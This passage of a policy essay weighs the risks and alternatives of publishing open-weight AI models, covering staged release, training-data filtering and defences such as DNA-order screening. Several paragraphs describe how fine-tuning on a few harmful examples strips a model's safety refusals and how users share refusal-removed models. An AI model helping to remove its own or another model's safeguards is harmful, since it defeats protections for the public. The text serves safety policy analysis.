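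Gomes mainly argues that restrictions move risk out of sight. Users who are refused access turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or private copies, and regulators know less than before. Gomes' evidence includes the chip-smuggling case and a 2025 survey by Gartner, a research firm, in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees used forbidden public AI tools.

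This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion cancels out the benefit. The employees in Gartner's survey broke office rules using tools anyone could open in a browser, which is much easier than obtaining an unpublished frontier model. Smugglers charge more than ordinary dealers and sometimes get caught. The argument applies best when a good substitute already exists, as it did for the narrow technique in the Amazon report, and much less to an ability that no open model yet has.

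Gomes also argues that restricting downloads does not address the real weakness, fine-tuning. In one experiment, researchers undermined the safeguards of a hosted OpenAI model with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Hosted models are vulnerable if the provider lets customers fine-tune them, but the provider can inspect the examples and close the account. It can do neither for a copy on a private server.

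### Alternatives to controlling publication

Özcan and colleagues would let developers open a model in stages as they demonstrate that it is safe. A developer might begin with a hosted service, then give copies to vetted users for approved purposes, and publish the weights only when tests and outside defences justified it. Under present conditions, this would depend on the Shanghai laboratory's goodwill. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, so a short voluntary delay is possible, but a laboratory might not wait six months while competitors published.

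Developers could also try to build safeguards that users cannot remove. Current safeguards are weak: the UK AI Security Institute found that training on a few dozen examples can remove them within minutes, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of model versions from which users have removed all refusals. Teaching a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, so some researchers remove that knowledge from the training data instead. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with material on biological weapons. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion weights, substantially resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with 300 million tokens of further training. However, a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt.

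The method appears to work less well for hacking, since Moonshot's similar cut to K3.1 Pro's training data made only a modest difference. A model that writes and repairs software well has learned much of what it needs to attack software. Few tasks outside biology require detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous, so developers can leave that out with less harm to the model's other abilities.

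Stronger defences help no matter who publishes the model or where the attacker downloads it. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter cybersecurity for power grids. They also recommend more careful screening of orders for synthetic DNA, because an AI model can explain how to make a pathogen but cannot supply the material. Stout wants defensive AI tools to spread as widely as possible. The draft bill that Cybersecurity Dive describes would require AI companies to give the maintainers of open-source software access to models that can find and fix flaws. In the Shanghai example, giving maintainers this access would be one of the most useful things Washington could do in two weeks without anyone else's agreement. But two weeks is too short to repair most of the world's software, so the programme would need to be running already.

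If American developers released safer open-weight models, as Hedlin recommends, a ministry in Jakarta could choose one whose developer had published its test results and removed the most dangerous biological knowledge from it. Criminals would still choose a model from Shanghai if it were better at hacking, so defenders would have to prepare for attacks that used it.
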